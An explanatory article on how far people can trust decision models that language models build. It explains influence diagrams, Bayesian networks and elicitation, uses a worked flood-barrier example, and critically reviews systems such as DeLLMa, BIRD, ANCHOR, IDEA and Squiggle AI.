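# Trusting decision models built by language models

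## Decision models and what changes when a language model writes them

A decision model is a formal representation of a choice, its uncertainties and its consequences, which a person or computer can use to work out a recommendation. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives two typical examples, an oil prospector deciding whether to drill and a patient with a suspected brain infection deciding whether to have a biopsy before treatment. Traditionally, a human analyst built the decision model through long conversations with people who knew the subject. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now build one from a written description of the problem. They choose the variables, fill in the probabilities and write the code that computes the answer.

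### The flood barrier

Suppose a town is deciding whether to buy a flood barrier. It describes its situation to a language model and gets back a decision model with four numbers. The barrier costs 2 million. The probability of a severe flood within ten years is p = 0.15. Such a flood does 20 million of damage if it gets into the town. If the town has the barrier, it holds with probability e = 0.8. The language model supplied all four numbers, and nobody in the town measured anything or consulted a hydrologist.

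The calculation compares expected costs, meaning each possible cost times its probability, added up:

- without the barrier: 0.15 × 20m = 3.0m
- with the barrier: 2m + 0.15 × 0.2 × 20m = 2.6m

The 0.2 is 1 − e, the chance that the barrier fails. Buying comes out 0.4m cheaper, so the recommendation is to buy. The 2.6m is an average of the two amounts the town could pay with the barrier, 2m with probability 0.97 and 22m with probability 0.03. Somewhat lower guesses for p or e would reverse the recommendation.

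The general rule is to maximise expected utility. The analyst gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the decision maker, then weights each utility by the outcome's probability, adds them up for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The town's calculation uses cost as a negative utility, which assumes that losing 20m is ten times as bad as losing 2m. A town that a 20m loss would bankrupt should not assume this. The rule is justified by a theorem, which *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern and to Savage: if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, then there are probabilities and utilities that represent those preferences. The theorem implies that some p exists for a rational town, but it gives no reason to think that p is 0.15.

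### Influence diagrams, Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs

An analyst would probably draw the town's problem as an influence diagram, a graph of decisions, uncertain events and values. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention to the mid-1970s. Before then, analysts used decision trees, which became awkward to handle because every combination of choices and events needs its own branch.

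*Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010) sets out the usual conventions. Rectangles stand for decisions, ovals for uncertain events and diamonds for values. An arrow into an oval or a diamond shows what that quantity depends on, while an arrow into a rectangle shows what the decision maker will know when choosing. The town's diagram has a rectangle for Barrier, ovals for Severe flood and Damage, and a diamond for Cost. Arrows run from Barrier and Severe flood to Damage, and from Barrier and Damage to Cost.

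The missing arrows matter too. There is none from Barrier to Severe flood, because buying a barrier does not change how high the river rises, and none from Severe flood to Barrier, because the town has to choose before it knows whether a severe flood will come. Drawing an arrow only allows for a dependence, but as Shachter explains, leaving one out is a strong claim that one thing is irrelevant to another, whatever numbers the analyst later puts in.

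The variables and arrows together make up the structure of the decision model. The numbers are its parameters. Many of the parameters sit in conditional probability tables, which list the probabilities of a variable's states for every combination of its parents' states (the parents being the variables with arrows into it). For Damage the table is short:

| Barrier bought | Severe flood | Probability of damage |
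|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0.2 |

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables alone, without decisions or values and without cycles, with one such table per variable. Its defining property is that the probability of any complete combination of states is a product of entries from the tables:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

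For instance, once the town has bought its barrier, the probability of a severe flood that also does damage is P(flood) × P(damage | flood) = 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. This saves no work with two variables but a great deal with eight. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, built a network of eight variables, each with two or three states, to study why people with diabetes in India might consult an Ayurvedic doctor. Those variables have 1,944 possible combinations of states, so a full listing would need 1,943 independent probabilities. The network needs 99, but this saving is justified only if the network is right to leave out the arrows it omits.

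A probabilistic program does a similar job in code. It states how the unknown quantities and the data arise, and software then infers the unknowns from the data. Suppose the town's archives cover ten decades, two of which had a severe flood. A program for estimating p could be three lines long:

```
p      ~ Beta(3, 17)       # belief about p before looking at the archives
floods ~ Binomial(10, p)   # decades with a severe flood, out of ten
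observe floods = 2
```

The first line is a prior, a probability distribution set before the data are considered. Its mean is 0.15, and it counts for as much as twenty decades of records, three of them with a flood. Combining it with the archives moves the estimate to 5/30, or about 0.17. Had the first line been Beta(30, 170), which has the same mean but ten times the weight, the archives would barely have moved the estimate (32/210, about 0.15). A prior therefore contains guesses about both the quantity and how firmly to hold that estimate, and a language model that writes the program supplies both. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) prints in full a prompt that requests priors. The prompt tells the language model to answer as an expert statistician who has not seen the dataset, and to give a mean, a spread and a one-sentence rationale for each coefficient of a regression (the weight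 that each input gets in a prediction).

### How analysts got structure and numbers from people

Elicitation means obtaining probabilities or values by asking for them, and until recently a person gave the answers. Experts can usually help draw a belief network's graph without much trouble. According to *Probability elicitation for belief networks* (Renooij, 2001), the probabilities are far harder to obtain, because databases are often incomplete or biased and published results hardly ever match the exact conditional probabilities the network needs. The remaining source is the experts' judgment.

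Much of the standard procedure comes from the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute, later SRI International, whose practice Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975), in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*, described early on. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, turned it into instructions for an interviewer, in five stages. Applied to the town's p, with a hydrologist in the other chair, the interview would go roughly like this:

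1. *Motivating.* The interviewer explains the purpose and looks for reasons the hydrologist might shade the answer, such as a stake in the barrier.
2. *Structuring.* They agree on exactly what the number refers to. The manual's test is whether a clairvoyant could settle the matter without asking for clarification. "A severe flood" fails this. "The river rises above five metres at the town bridge at least once in the next ten years" passes.
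3. *Conditioning.* The interviewer brings more of the hydrologist's knowledge to the surface, for example by asking for an explanation of some extreme outcome as though it had already happened.
4. *Encoding.* The hydrologist chooses between betting on the flood and betting that a spinner lands on the orange part of a wheel. The interviewer changes the size of the orange part until the hydrologist has no preference, and its share of the wheel is then the probability.
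5. *Verifying.* The interviewer checks whether the hydrologist would be willing to bet real stakes on the result.

One such interview takes 30 to 90 minutes because people's unaided answers are poor. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) describes asking participants in his courses for the probability that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 8 million, and the probability that it exceeded 2 million. Those who were asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average to both questions, because their judgment shifted towards the first number they saw. He also reports studies in which ranges that people gave as 95% certain contained the true value as little as 65% of the time.

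O'Hagan also describes a full-scale exercise, a one-day workshop in 2014 for a project that the UK Department of Health commissioned. Five experts, among them an epidemiologist and a director of public health, judged how many long-term illnesses people over 85 would have in 2035. They worked from a dossier of evidence that everyone had read beforehand, and spent the morning on training and practice. The written record names the participants, lists their conflicts of interest and sets out the arguments behind the final distribution, so an outsider can judge whether to adopt that distribution.

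In this tradition, the decision maker has the final say over the numbers. Staël von Holstein and Matheson hold that an analysis must rest on the decision maker's own beliefs and preferences. The decision maker may refer a question to an expert, and then accepts or changes the expert's answer.

### What a language model changes

The most obvious change is speed. Bielza and colleagues estimate that the SRI procedure takes up to thirty minutes per parameter, which for the 99 parameters of the Ayurvedic network would mean up to fifty hours of interviews. Rahul and Chowdhury filled the network's tables in about two hours for about six dollars, and they say a human survey takes weeks and costs orders of magnitude more. They set the structure themselves, using established theories in health psychology. Then they used 8,601 calls to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to invent 100 Indian customers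 and answer as each of them for every row of every table. For each entry, they dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers and averaged the rest. Other systems use a language model for the structure as well. *LAMDA*, for example, drafts the whole influence diagram from text, subject to human review.

Saving the fifty hours also removes the person whose judgement the number expresses. O'Hagan asks of any distribution that merges several experts' views, "Whose probability distribution is this?" The question is hard to answer for five real experts, and harder for the Ayurvedic tables, whose respondents include an invented housewife from Uttar Pradesh and an invented software engineer from Bengaluru. Rahul and Chowdhury sensibly advise organisations to record the provider, the version of the language model, the invented personas and the prompts. This record lets someone else repeat the procedure,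 but it doesn't give the grounds for any particular probability, which the town would want to know for its 0.15. Some tools are designed to supply those grounds. *Distribird* (2026) builds priors from published studies and records the source of each one, so that sceptical readers can look it up.

A language model's draft also looks finished from the start. A human-built decision model usually develops through rough prototypes, and blank cells show where its builders lack knowledge. Experts' reluctance to give numbers is also informative. Renooij notes that they dislike writing down numbers for subjective probabilities, because numbers suggest an accuracy they feel they cannot provide. A language model will normally fill every cell on request, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether a probability of 0.15 is based on a century of river records or on nothing.

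### The case for writing it down, and the worry

Even so, the town may be better off with this decision model than with the obvious alternative, a paragraph of advice from a chatbot on whether to buy the barrier. Such a paragraph contains little to argue with. With the decision model, a hydrologist can dispute p, an engineer can dispute e, and anyone can see how the recommendation would be affected if they are right. The town has to guess about the flood even if nobody writes the numbers down, since buying the barrier and not buying it are both bets.

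A case in Shachter's chapter shows why it helps to make assumptions visible. From 1956, the accepted mathematics of bidding for contracts wrongly assumed that once a company knows its own bid, its rivals' bids carry no further information about what the contract is worth. But a company that outbids everyone has probably overestimated the value, an effect known as the winner's curse. The mistake cost oil companies many extra millions on leases along the Gulf Coast before three analysts found it in 1971. The assumption was easy to miss in the equations, but it appears in a graph as a missing arrow. The example also shows the limits of formal models, since the faulty mathematics was itself a formal model and experts accepted it for fifteen years.

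Building a decision model also helps the builder understand the problem, which Bielza and colleagues count among the main benefits of influence diagrams. A town council that receives a complete diagram from a language model two minutes after asking for it has skipped the process that produces this understanding.

The main worry is that the calculations are exact but their inputs are guesses. Rahul and Chowdhury report that 53.4% of their simulated population has a high intention to see an Ayurvedic doctor, that raising everyone's confidence in following the treatment would lift this only to 54.4%, and that shifting community norms would lift it to 60.9%. They use differences like these to advise providers where to spend money. To get the figures, they filled the tables with the language model's answers, drew 100,000 artificial customers from those tables, and re-estimated the tables from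 the artificial customers. A larger sample would bring the estimates closer to the language model's answers, but not to the behaviour of actual patients. The two researchers acknowledge that the simulation cannot validate the network against real behaviour. Reporting the percentages to a third digit is false precision, because it states them more exactly than the knowledge behind them allows.

Numbers from human experts can mislead in the same way, and some warnings about this predate language models. Morgan cautioned in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for needed science. Morgan (2014) adds in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* that on some topics no expert knows enough to make an informed prediction. An interviewer may discover this while looking for an expert, but someone who prompts a language model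 probably will not.

### Structure, parameters and computation

Trust in a decision model can therefore mean trust in its structure, its parameters or its computation, and good evidence for one is not evidence for the others. In the town's model, the structure includes the assumption that the town can only buy this barrier or do nothing. The parameters are the four numbers. The computation turns those numbers into 3.0m and 2.6m. Anyone can check it by hand, and it would still be correct if p were very wrong.

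The grounds for trusting a decision model can differ from one part to another, as they do in the Ayurvedic network. Its computation runs on pgmpy, an open-source library that outsiders can inspect and test. Its structure comes from published theories that psychologists have argued over for decades, although the researchers still had to decide which arrows to draw. Its 99 parameters come from one language model's answers, which the two researchers looked over and found plausible. The bidding formula's fault, by contrast, was in its structure, so neither better estimates of what the leases were worth nor a more careful calculation would have removed it.

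## How language models turn a description into a decision model

Software that drafts influence diagrams is older than language models. *Graph-Grammar Assistance for Automated Generation of Influence Diagrams* (Egar, 2013), which dates from 1993, described a program that arranged a list of a patient's concerns into a diagram. The concerns had to be in standard medical terms because the program relied on each type of medical concept having a usual place in such diagrams. Human analysts then supplied every probability and utility.

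Current systems start from ordinary prose and supply the numbers too. Most follow some version of the seven steps below, and at each one the language model makes choices that nobody asked it to make. For the town's barrier, they would go roughly like this:

1. *Extract.* The language model picks out the decision, the uncertain events and the values. The town only mentioned a barrier, so the language model settles whether insurance, a higher embankment or waiting a year also count as options. It also settles the ten-year horizon and whose losses matter.
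2. *Draw the dependencies.* Suppose the draft has one oval for the height of the flood and another for whether the barrier holds. Leaving out the arrow between them assumes that the barrier holds as often against a record flood as against a moderate one.
3. *Supply the numbers.* Some of these are easy to overlook. The town's calculation counts a flood in year nine as heavily as one next month, which amounts to a discount rate of zero.
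4. *Compile.* The language model rewrites the draft in a form that software can run, and this fixes the level of detail. In the town's table damage is all or nothing, so no flood ever does 5 million of damage.
5. *Repair.* If the software rejects the draft, the error message goes back to the language model. When a row of probabilities adds up to 1.1, the language model chooses which entry to lower.
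6. *Compute.* Ordinary software works out the expected costs. The language model has no part in the arithmetic, but it has already chosen what to compute, which here is the average cost and not the chance of a loss that would bankrupt the town.
7. *Explain.* The language model writes a summary for the council, and so picks which assumptions the council hears about.

A human analyst also makes all these choices, but does so with other people. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes the analyst as a process consultant who works with the decision maker and other key people until the decision model is "requisite", meaning sufficient in form and content to resolve the problem. Any of these people can point out a missing option, such as the town buying insurance.

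### Verifying, running and repairing a draft

*LAMDA* covers most of this sequence, whereas tools such as PromptBN stop at the structure. It prompts a language model for the elements of an influence diagram, checks the output and regenerates the faulty parts. *LAMDA* also introduces a data set of typical decision problems under risk. On these problems, the method made better decisions than language models did alone or with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers.

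The developers then ran LAMDA on discussions among groups of disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. *Talks and presentations*, a page that carries the abstract of a 2025 conference talk on the system, adds that they extended it to aggregate opinions from several sources. This exercise is closer to traditional elicitation than a council typing a prompt, because the information came from discussions among experts. But a discussion rarely provides a number for every cell of every table, so the missing numbers have to come from somewhere else. Because the pandemic was hypothetical, the exercise also could not show whether the resulting recommendations would have worked.

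Automatic checks are good at catching errors of form, such as arrows that run in a circle, a table that lacks a column for one of its parents, or probabilities that do not add up to one. They do not test whether a probability is accurate, so they would accept 0.015 or 0.5 as readily as the town's 0.15.

The repair loop is easiest to see in Squiggle AI, a tool from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that builds estimation software. A user types in a question, such as whether to open a bubble tea shop in Berkeley, and the tool returns a cost-effectiveness estimate as a program in Squiggle, the institute's own language. A quantity in Squiggle can be a probability distribution instead of a single number. At launch, the tool used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the programs. The language model first drafts a program. The tool then runs it and sends any errors back to the model,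 repeating this until the code runs. Two optional steps then revise the estimates and write documentation, as many times as the user likes.

Most runs take between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, cost 10 to 35 US cents and produce 100 to 200 lines of code. The lead developer, who was also the main user, says building an estimate used to take him two to three hours and now takes 10 to 30 minutes. In the months before the release, 30 people outside the team ran the tool 168 times. That is modest, but there is less evidence of ordinary use for the other systems in this section.

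The developers tell users not to trust the default distributions or the key assumptions, because the language model is often highly overconfident, even when prompted not to be. It also leaves out important considerations, and separate runs on the same question often produce very different results. One program estimated the social benefit of smoking for a teenager at $500 to $2,000 a year, a range the developers call clearly overconfident. The loop stops once the code runs, regardless of the quality of the estimate, because the developers have no quantitative measure of that quality. This is partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things people ask about.

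They advise generating two to four versions of each estimate and comparing them. This helps only if the versions can differ, because runs that share inputs and methods can agree on a bad guess. When a reader asked about the European Union rule that keeps plastic caps attached to bottles, the lead developer ran the question several times. The two runs that started from the same pasted-in research both estimated a cost of about €5.1 billion and a health benefit of only 30 to 3,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by health). He found the cost reasonable as a first pass but the health figure suspect, since both programs had used a direct guess instead of calculating it from parts.

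### Choosing the option with the best expected result

Squiggle AI leaves it to the language model how to arrive at each number. DeLLMa, the system that Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeLLMa*, describe, prescribes a procedure. The user provides a goal, a list of options and some background documents. In the running example, a Californian farmer with 10 acres wants to plant whichever fruit will earn the most next year. The procedure has four steps:

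1. *States.* The language model names uncertain factors that matter, such as drought or the price of avocados, and a few possible values for each. A state of the world is one value for every factor, so ten factors with three values each would make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.
2. *Likelihoods.* The language model rates each value on a six-word scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A fixed dictionary turns the words into numbers, and a program rescales them so that each factor's numbers add up to one.
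3. *Utilities.* The program samples some states, pairs each with every option, and has the language model rank batches of pairs. One pair might be avocados in a year of continued drought and steady yields. The Bradley–Terry method, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, then gives each pair a utility.
4. *Choice.* The program estimates each option's expected utility from the sampled states and recommends the option with the highest:

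U(a) ≈ (1/|S|) × Σ U(θ, a), summed over the sampled states θ in S

In the second step, the probability a word produces depends on how many alternatives the language model happens to list. Suppose the dictionary assigns 0.8 to "likely" and 0.2 to "unlikely". If the language model calls continued drought likely and lists two unlikely alternatives, drought gets a probability of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. With four unlikely alternatives, it gets 0.8/1.6, or 0.5. The program also treats the factors as independent to simplify computation, so a severe drought doesn't make a poor avocado yield more probable.

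In the third step, nobody consults the farmer. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4's rankings against people's preferences on 412 pairs, with themselves and five volunteers as the annotators. GPT-4's rankings matched the annotators' preferences 68.4% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (67.0%). But people who disagree on a third of the comparisons do not share one utility function, and a particular farmer's preferences could differ from GPT-4's rankings just as often.

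For the main test, Liu and colleagues gave the language models a US government report on fruit markets from September 2021, along with price and yield figures. They wrote one question for each of the 120 possible sets of two or more fruits from a list of seven. The right answer was the fruit whose price times yield was highest the following year. At its best settings, DeLLMa got 73.3% of these right. It also got 64.2% right on 120 questions about which of several stocks would return the most over December 2023. OpenAI's o1-preview, answering directly, scored 33.3% on the fruit questions and 35.0% on the stock questions.

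These results are based on less evidence than 240 questions would normally provide. The correct answers to all 120 fruit questions come from one ranking of seven fruits in one year. The best fruit that year is the correct answer to 63 of them, so a method that recognised only that fruit and got every other fruit question wrong would still score 52.5% on this set.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used a cheaper configuration that discarded the language model's likelihoods and treated all values of each factor as equally likely. GPT-4's score fell from 60.0% to 58.3%, a difference of two questions. Gemini 1.5 also answered two fewer correctly, but Claude 3 answered ten fewer. With GPT-4, most of the benefit seems to come from ranking concrete scenarios, and the system could have picked the right fruit even with quite poor probabilities.

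They tested the probabilities separately by looking up what had actually happened to the factors. GPT-4's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.062 on average. When they replaced the true answers with random ones, the gap averaged 0.135, with a standard deviation of 0.092. GPT-4's result is less than one standard deviation better than this random average, so the test is weak evidence that its forecasts match real outcomes.

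Another system, DecisionFlow (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reached similar scores without separately forecasting the states. It has a language model list the attributes that matter, rate each option on them and weight the ratings. It then drops ratings with very low weights and adds up the rest. On the fruit questions, it scored 74.5% with GPT-4 and 72.2% with the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B. On 200 medical triage scenarios, where the right choice depends on a stated principle such as fairness, it averaged 79% with GPT-4o, compared with 69% for the best prompting method.

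Chen and colleagues also reran DeLLMa. One version averaged 66% across fruit and stocks with GPT-4 but only 31% with GPT-4o, about the same as random guessing. A score may not carry over to a newer language model, so anyone who switches should repeat the evaluation.

### Combining factors into one probability

BIRD has the narrower task of estimating how probable one of two outcomes is from a partial description. One example in *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is whether a government should build a charging station at a given location. The language model first writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would make that outcome more likely, and condenses the sentences into factors. It then classifies each value of a factor by the outcome it supports, and the program discards factors that make no difference.

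Next comes the table that links the factors to the outcome. With six factors of two values each, the table has 64 rows. BIRD gives each factor value its own probability of the outcome, P(O | fⱼ), and combines them with a formula:

P(O | f₁, …, f_N) = ∏ P(O | fⱼ) / [ ∏ P(O | fⱼ) + ∏ (1 − P(O | fⱼ)) ]

BIRD estimates the individual probabilities by having the language model judge 128 random combinations on a seven-point verbal scale. It converts "very unlikely" to 0%, "unlikely" to 20% and so on up to 100% for "very likely". Then it adjusts the individual probabilities until the formula reproduces these judgements as closely as possible. This evens out the occasional strange answer but cannot remove a bias that runs through all 128, because the probabilities are fitted to the language model's own judgements.

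For each new case, the language model selects the factors whose values the description determines. BIRD treats the possible values of each remaining factor as equally probable.

The formula assumes that the factors are separate pieces of evidence. If two factors each make the outcome 75% probable on their own, together they give 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625), or 90%. But if both describe the same fact, as "the embankment is old" and "the embankment is past its design life" do, the probability should stay at 75%.

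Feng and colleagues tested whether BIRD's probabilities rank conditions the way people do. Crowd workers read two conditions that favoured the same outcome and judged which gave stronger support, or whether they were equal. BIRD assigned a probability to each condition separately, and the two probabilities had to match the workers' judgment. The results were scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a method's verdicts that are right with the share of true cases it finds. On 350 pairs, BIRD scored 0.59 and GPT-4 answering directly scored 0.29, while random guessing would score 0.33. A crude version of BIRD that gave every factor value a fixed 75%, 50% or 25%, without any fitting, scored 0.57.

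This test matters for comparing charging station sites, but it does not show that the probabilities are right, since 0.70 and 0.60 would pass just as 0.95 and 0.85 would. The town's recommendation depends on the size of p, which the order of conditions cannot determine. In a second test, which required picking the more likely outcome, BIRD with Llama 3.1 beat chain-of-thought prompting by only one to two percentage points on each of three benchmarks.

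*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses weaknesses in BIRD, including that it returns "unknown" when a description matches none of its factors. Feng and colleagues had removed those cases before scoring. With them left in, and with a different language model (Qwen2.5-72B), BIRD scored 0.42. Forcing it to match every description to something raised its score to 0.53. ANCHOR generates many more factors, sorts them into themed clusters and searches the clusters for matches. It found a match for 99.95% of the descriptions and scored 0.61, while processing about a quarter as much text as BIRD.

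The other weakness is that overlapping factors are counted twice. ANCHOR has the language model propose latent variables, meaning unobserved causes that several factors share. "Old embankment" and "past its design life" could both be grouped under "weak flood defences", so that the second fact adds little once the first is known. The system computes one answer with these latent variables and another with a simpler network that lacks them, then takes a weighted average. Removing the part with latent variables cut the score from 0.60 to 0.51 with the 72-billion-parameter language model, but only from 0.57 to 0.56 with a smaller one.

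ANCHOR also skips the fitting and gets every parameter directly from the language model. For each factor, the language model gives the probability of the outcome given that factor, and ANCHOR uses this as the probability of the factor given the outcome. In the simpler network, this swap does no harm if the two outcomes are equally probable beforehand, which ANCHOR assumes. For a rare event, it can cause large errors. Suppose 15% of towns like this one have a severe flood in ten years, and two separate facts about the town would each raise that to 20%. Both together should raise it to about 26%. The simpler network starts from 50%, so it treats each 20% as evidence against a flood and returns 6%. This error is unlikely to show up on the benchmark, because about as many of its conditions favour one outcome as the other.

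Qiu and colleagues report that performance hardly depends on which language model supplies the probabilities, as long as it gives a coarse signal. This makes the method easier to reuse, but suggests that the benchmark does not need precise numbers. They also warn that reducing the number of "unknown" answers can lead the system to give a confident wrong match where it should have abstained, and they recommend human oversight and regular audits. "Unknown" might be the most useful answer for a town with no river records.

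A third system, *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), estimates the probabilities that words like "likely" stand for, whereas BIRD fixes them in advance ("likely" is 80%). IDEA collects the language model's verbal judgements on up to 256 combinations of factors and starts from values that psychologists have published for such words. It uses these values to fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the factors, then adjusts the values based on the regression, and repeats both steps until little changes. IDEA also drops BIRD's assumption that factors are independent when it fills in missing ones, so that a high income tends to come with a steady job.

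Running on Qwen-3-32B, IDEA chose the right option 78.6% of the time across five data sets, compared with 77.9% for GPT-5.2 answering directly. The gap was much wider on the ordering test, where IDEA scored 0.69 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.40. Evidently, a language model can be good at picking the likelier outcome but still judge poorly how likely it is. IDEA's word values come from the language model's own answers, and the fit uses no records of real events. The procedure therefore makes the numbers consistent with one another, which is a weaker property than the calibration He and colleagues claim.

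### Explaining the result and correcting it

After DecisionFlow picks an option, the language model writes a rationale. It is instructed to name the attributes that mattered most, the constraints that ruled out alternatives and how the option compares with the runner-up. Chen and colleagues want the rationale to follow from the scores, and a reader can check it against them. But the arithmetic doesn't control what the model writes, so the rationale can still stress an attribute that carried little weight.

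*ABDA-NL* (2026) avoids this by keeping the language model out of the core explanation. It is a tool for a different kind of formal reasoning, in which software works out which arguments defeat which. Fixed templates turn the software's steps into sentences, so the same reasoning always yields the same text. The language model answers follow-up questions and translates a user's new facts or rules into formal statements, which the user sees in their exact form before the tool applies them. The same precaution would suit the town, because the council could read "damage is either 20 million or nothing" and object before anything is computed.

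A formal structure also makes corrections more reliable, which is probably the best argument for building a decision model. He and colleagues told language models to ignore a particular factor and measured how much of its influence disappeared. With Qwen-3-32B, the instruction removed between 6% and 41% of it, depending on the prompting method. In IDEA, a user can set the factor's coefficient to zero, which necessarily removes all of its influence on the fitted formula. In a small user study, experts who edited IDEA's parameters corrected 38% of its errors, while equivalent feedback in words corrected 12% of the errors of chain-of-thought prompting.

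The language models behind these results are mostly several generations old:

| System | Language models that did the building | What counted as a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa | GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 | the best fruit or stock in one past period |
| DecisionFlow | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, GPT-4, GPT-4o | the same, plus triage choices that fit a stated principle |
| BIRD | Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 70B | crowd workers' ordering of conditions; benchmark labels |
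| ANCHOR | Qwen2.5 32B and 72B | human ordering of conditions; benchmark labels |
| IDEA | Qwen-3 4B, 8B and 32B | human ordering of conditions; benchmark labels, including past loans and stock movements |
| Squiggle AI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no formal test |

GPT-5.2, the newest language model in these comparisons, was tested only on answering directly, so the tests don't show whether building a decision model would improve the choices of a language model that strong. IDEA was more accurate than GPT-5.2 by less than one percentage point.

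Almost all of these tests compare a system's answer with a known label. In *Enabling Robust Epidemic Control via LLM-Elicited Causal Discovery* (2026), Go, Qian and Yoon instead measured the results of plans based on a language model's output. Without current data, the language model supplied a causal graph and a prior for an epidemic, and a planning program used them to set five kinds of non-drug measures. In one mode, the language model's prior led to 25.8% fewer total infections than a baseline without such content. Go and colleagues call the prior's role "bounded but useful". The epidemic was simulated with fixed equations, so the planner was never tested on a disease that behaved in ways the equations left out.

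## Checking the question, the variables and the dependencies

A reviewer should check the decision model's question, variables and dependencies before its numbers, because better numbers cannot fix a faulty structure.

### Options and objectives

The town's decision model compares one barrier with doing nothing. Suppose an engineer could raise the existing embankment for 1m, and the higher embankment would hold in half of all severe floods. Its expected cost would be 1m + 0.15 × 0.5 × 20m = 2.5m, which is less than the barrier's 2.6m. Even if the model's four original numbers were all correct, the town would still buy the barrier, because the model leaves out the embankment.

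Language models are good at widening a list of criteria when asked. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) had ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 help an imaginary buyer choose an electric car in Slovenia for up to 35,000 euros. They used DEX, a method that arranges criteria in a tree and combines them with if-then tables instead of numerical weights. In about a minute, the chatbots produced long, organised lists of criteria, from charging speed to resale value. The three analysts, who have decades of experience with DEX, call this the most important single contribution of language models to such work and say it can save days or even weeks.

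The chatbots did less well on objectives. They filled the if-then tables with preferences generalised from their training text, and these may differ substantially from the user's. The buyer's opening request mentioned only a price limit and a country, but ChatGPT's tree included towing capacity and roof load. It rated the small Fiat 500e below the other cars and listed a towing allowance and roof rails among the changes that would raise the car's rating. A buyer who will never tow anything should delete the towing capacity branch.

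Bohanec and colleagues also saw the chatbots change the decision model's criteria, scales, rules and even evaluation method from one prompt to the next without notice. After ChatGPT wrote the if-then tables, its explanation described a different method, which combined the main branches with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In another session it displayed a convincing weighted sum that totalled 3.15 instead of the correct 3.2. The analysts judged these sessions by eye and did not measure how often each fault occurred. Still, their remedy takes little effort: using the language model to propose criteria and options, saving the structure to a file, and doing the rest in dedicated software. The file also gives a reviewer one fixed version to check.

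### Which quantity a number stands for

A variable can have the right name and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the 20m for flood damage came from the town's records, and crews had laid sandbags before every flood in those records. The figure would then be the damage with sandbags, but the town's calculation uses it as the damage with no defence. The better the sandbags worked, the more the figure would understate the damage without them.

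In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) use the term "decision dependency" for this problem, where past decisions affected the outcomes in the data. Their main example is a child-welfare hotline. Staff "screen in" some calls, which leads to an investigation and family services, and screen out the rest. To decide about a new call, they need to estimate the risk that someone will report the child again within six months if they screen the call out.

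X is what staff know about a case, T is the decision (1 for screened in, 0 for screened out) and Y is the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the case would have had without intervention. Staff need E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention given what they know about the case. A program trained on all the records instead estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under staff's past decisions.

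The difference can reverse a ranking. One group of children might have a 60% risk if staff screen them out and a 10% risk if staff screen them in. If staff recognised the danger and screened in nine out of ten, the recorded rate would be 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%. Suppose another group has a 20% risk either way. A program trained on the records would rank the second group as higher risk, and so steer staff away from the children whom services help most.

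The remedy is to learn from the cases that staff screened out:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Switching from all cases to screened-out cases is valid only if, among cases with the same X, the screening decision was unrelated to how the case would have gone without intervention. Statisticians call this conditional ignorability. It fails if, for example, staff screened a case in because they heard fear in the caller's voice, but the data don't record it. For screened-out cases, Y can replace Y(0) because the recorded outcome is the outcome without intervention. The method also needs some screened-out cases of every kind for which it will make predictions, a condition called overlap.

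Zhang and Coston tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on this problem, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Besides child welfare, they used a healthcare setting and an employment setting. The healthcare target was a patient's expected costs without a care programme, and the employment target was a person's expected earnings without job training. Each prompt described the task and the columns, showed ten sample rows and asked for Python code. The child-welfare prompt stated that screened-in families received services such as counselling and home visits.

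Seven versions of the prompt gave different amounts of guidance, and each language model answered each version 30 times per data set. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the code without running it. In the main check on the newer models, its verdict on the code matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 cases. The table gives the percentage of responses whose code aimed at the right quantity, with the August models before the slash and the September models after it:

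| What the prompt added | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 / 23 | 0 / 2 | 20 / 78 |
| how the decision may affect outcomes, and when staff will use the prediction | 51 / 100 | 57 / 99 | 51 / 99 |
| that description, with a brief mention of the target | 56 / 99 | 67 / 99 | 79 / 100 |
| that description, with the target spelled out | 68 / 100 | 72 / 99 | 78 / 100 |
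| the target in formal notation and the ignorability assumption | 93 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
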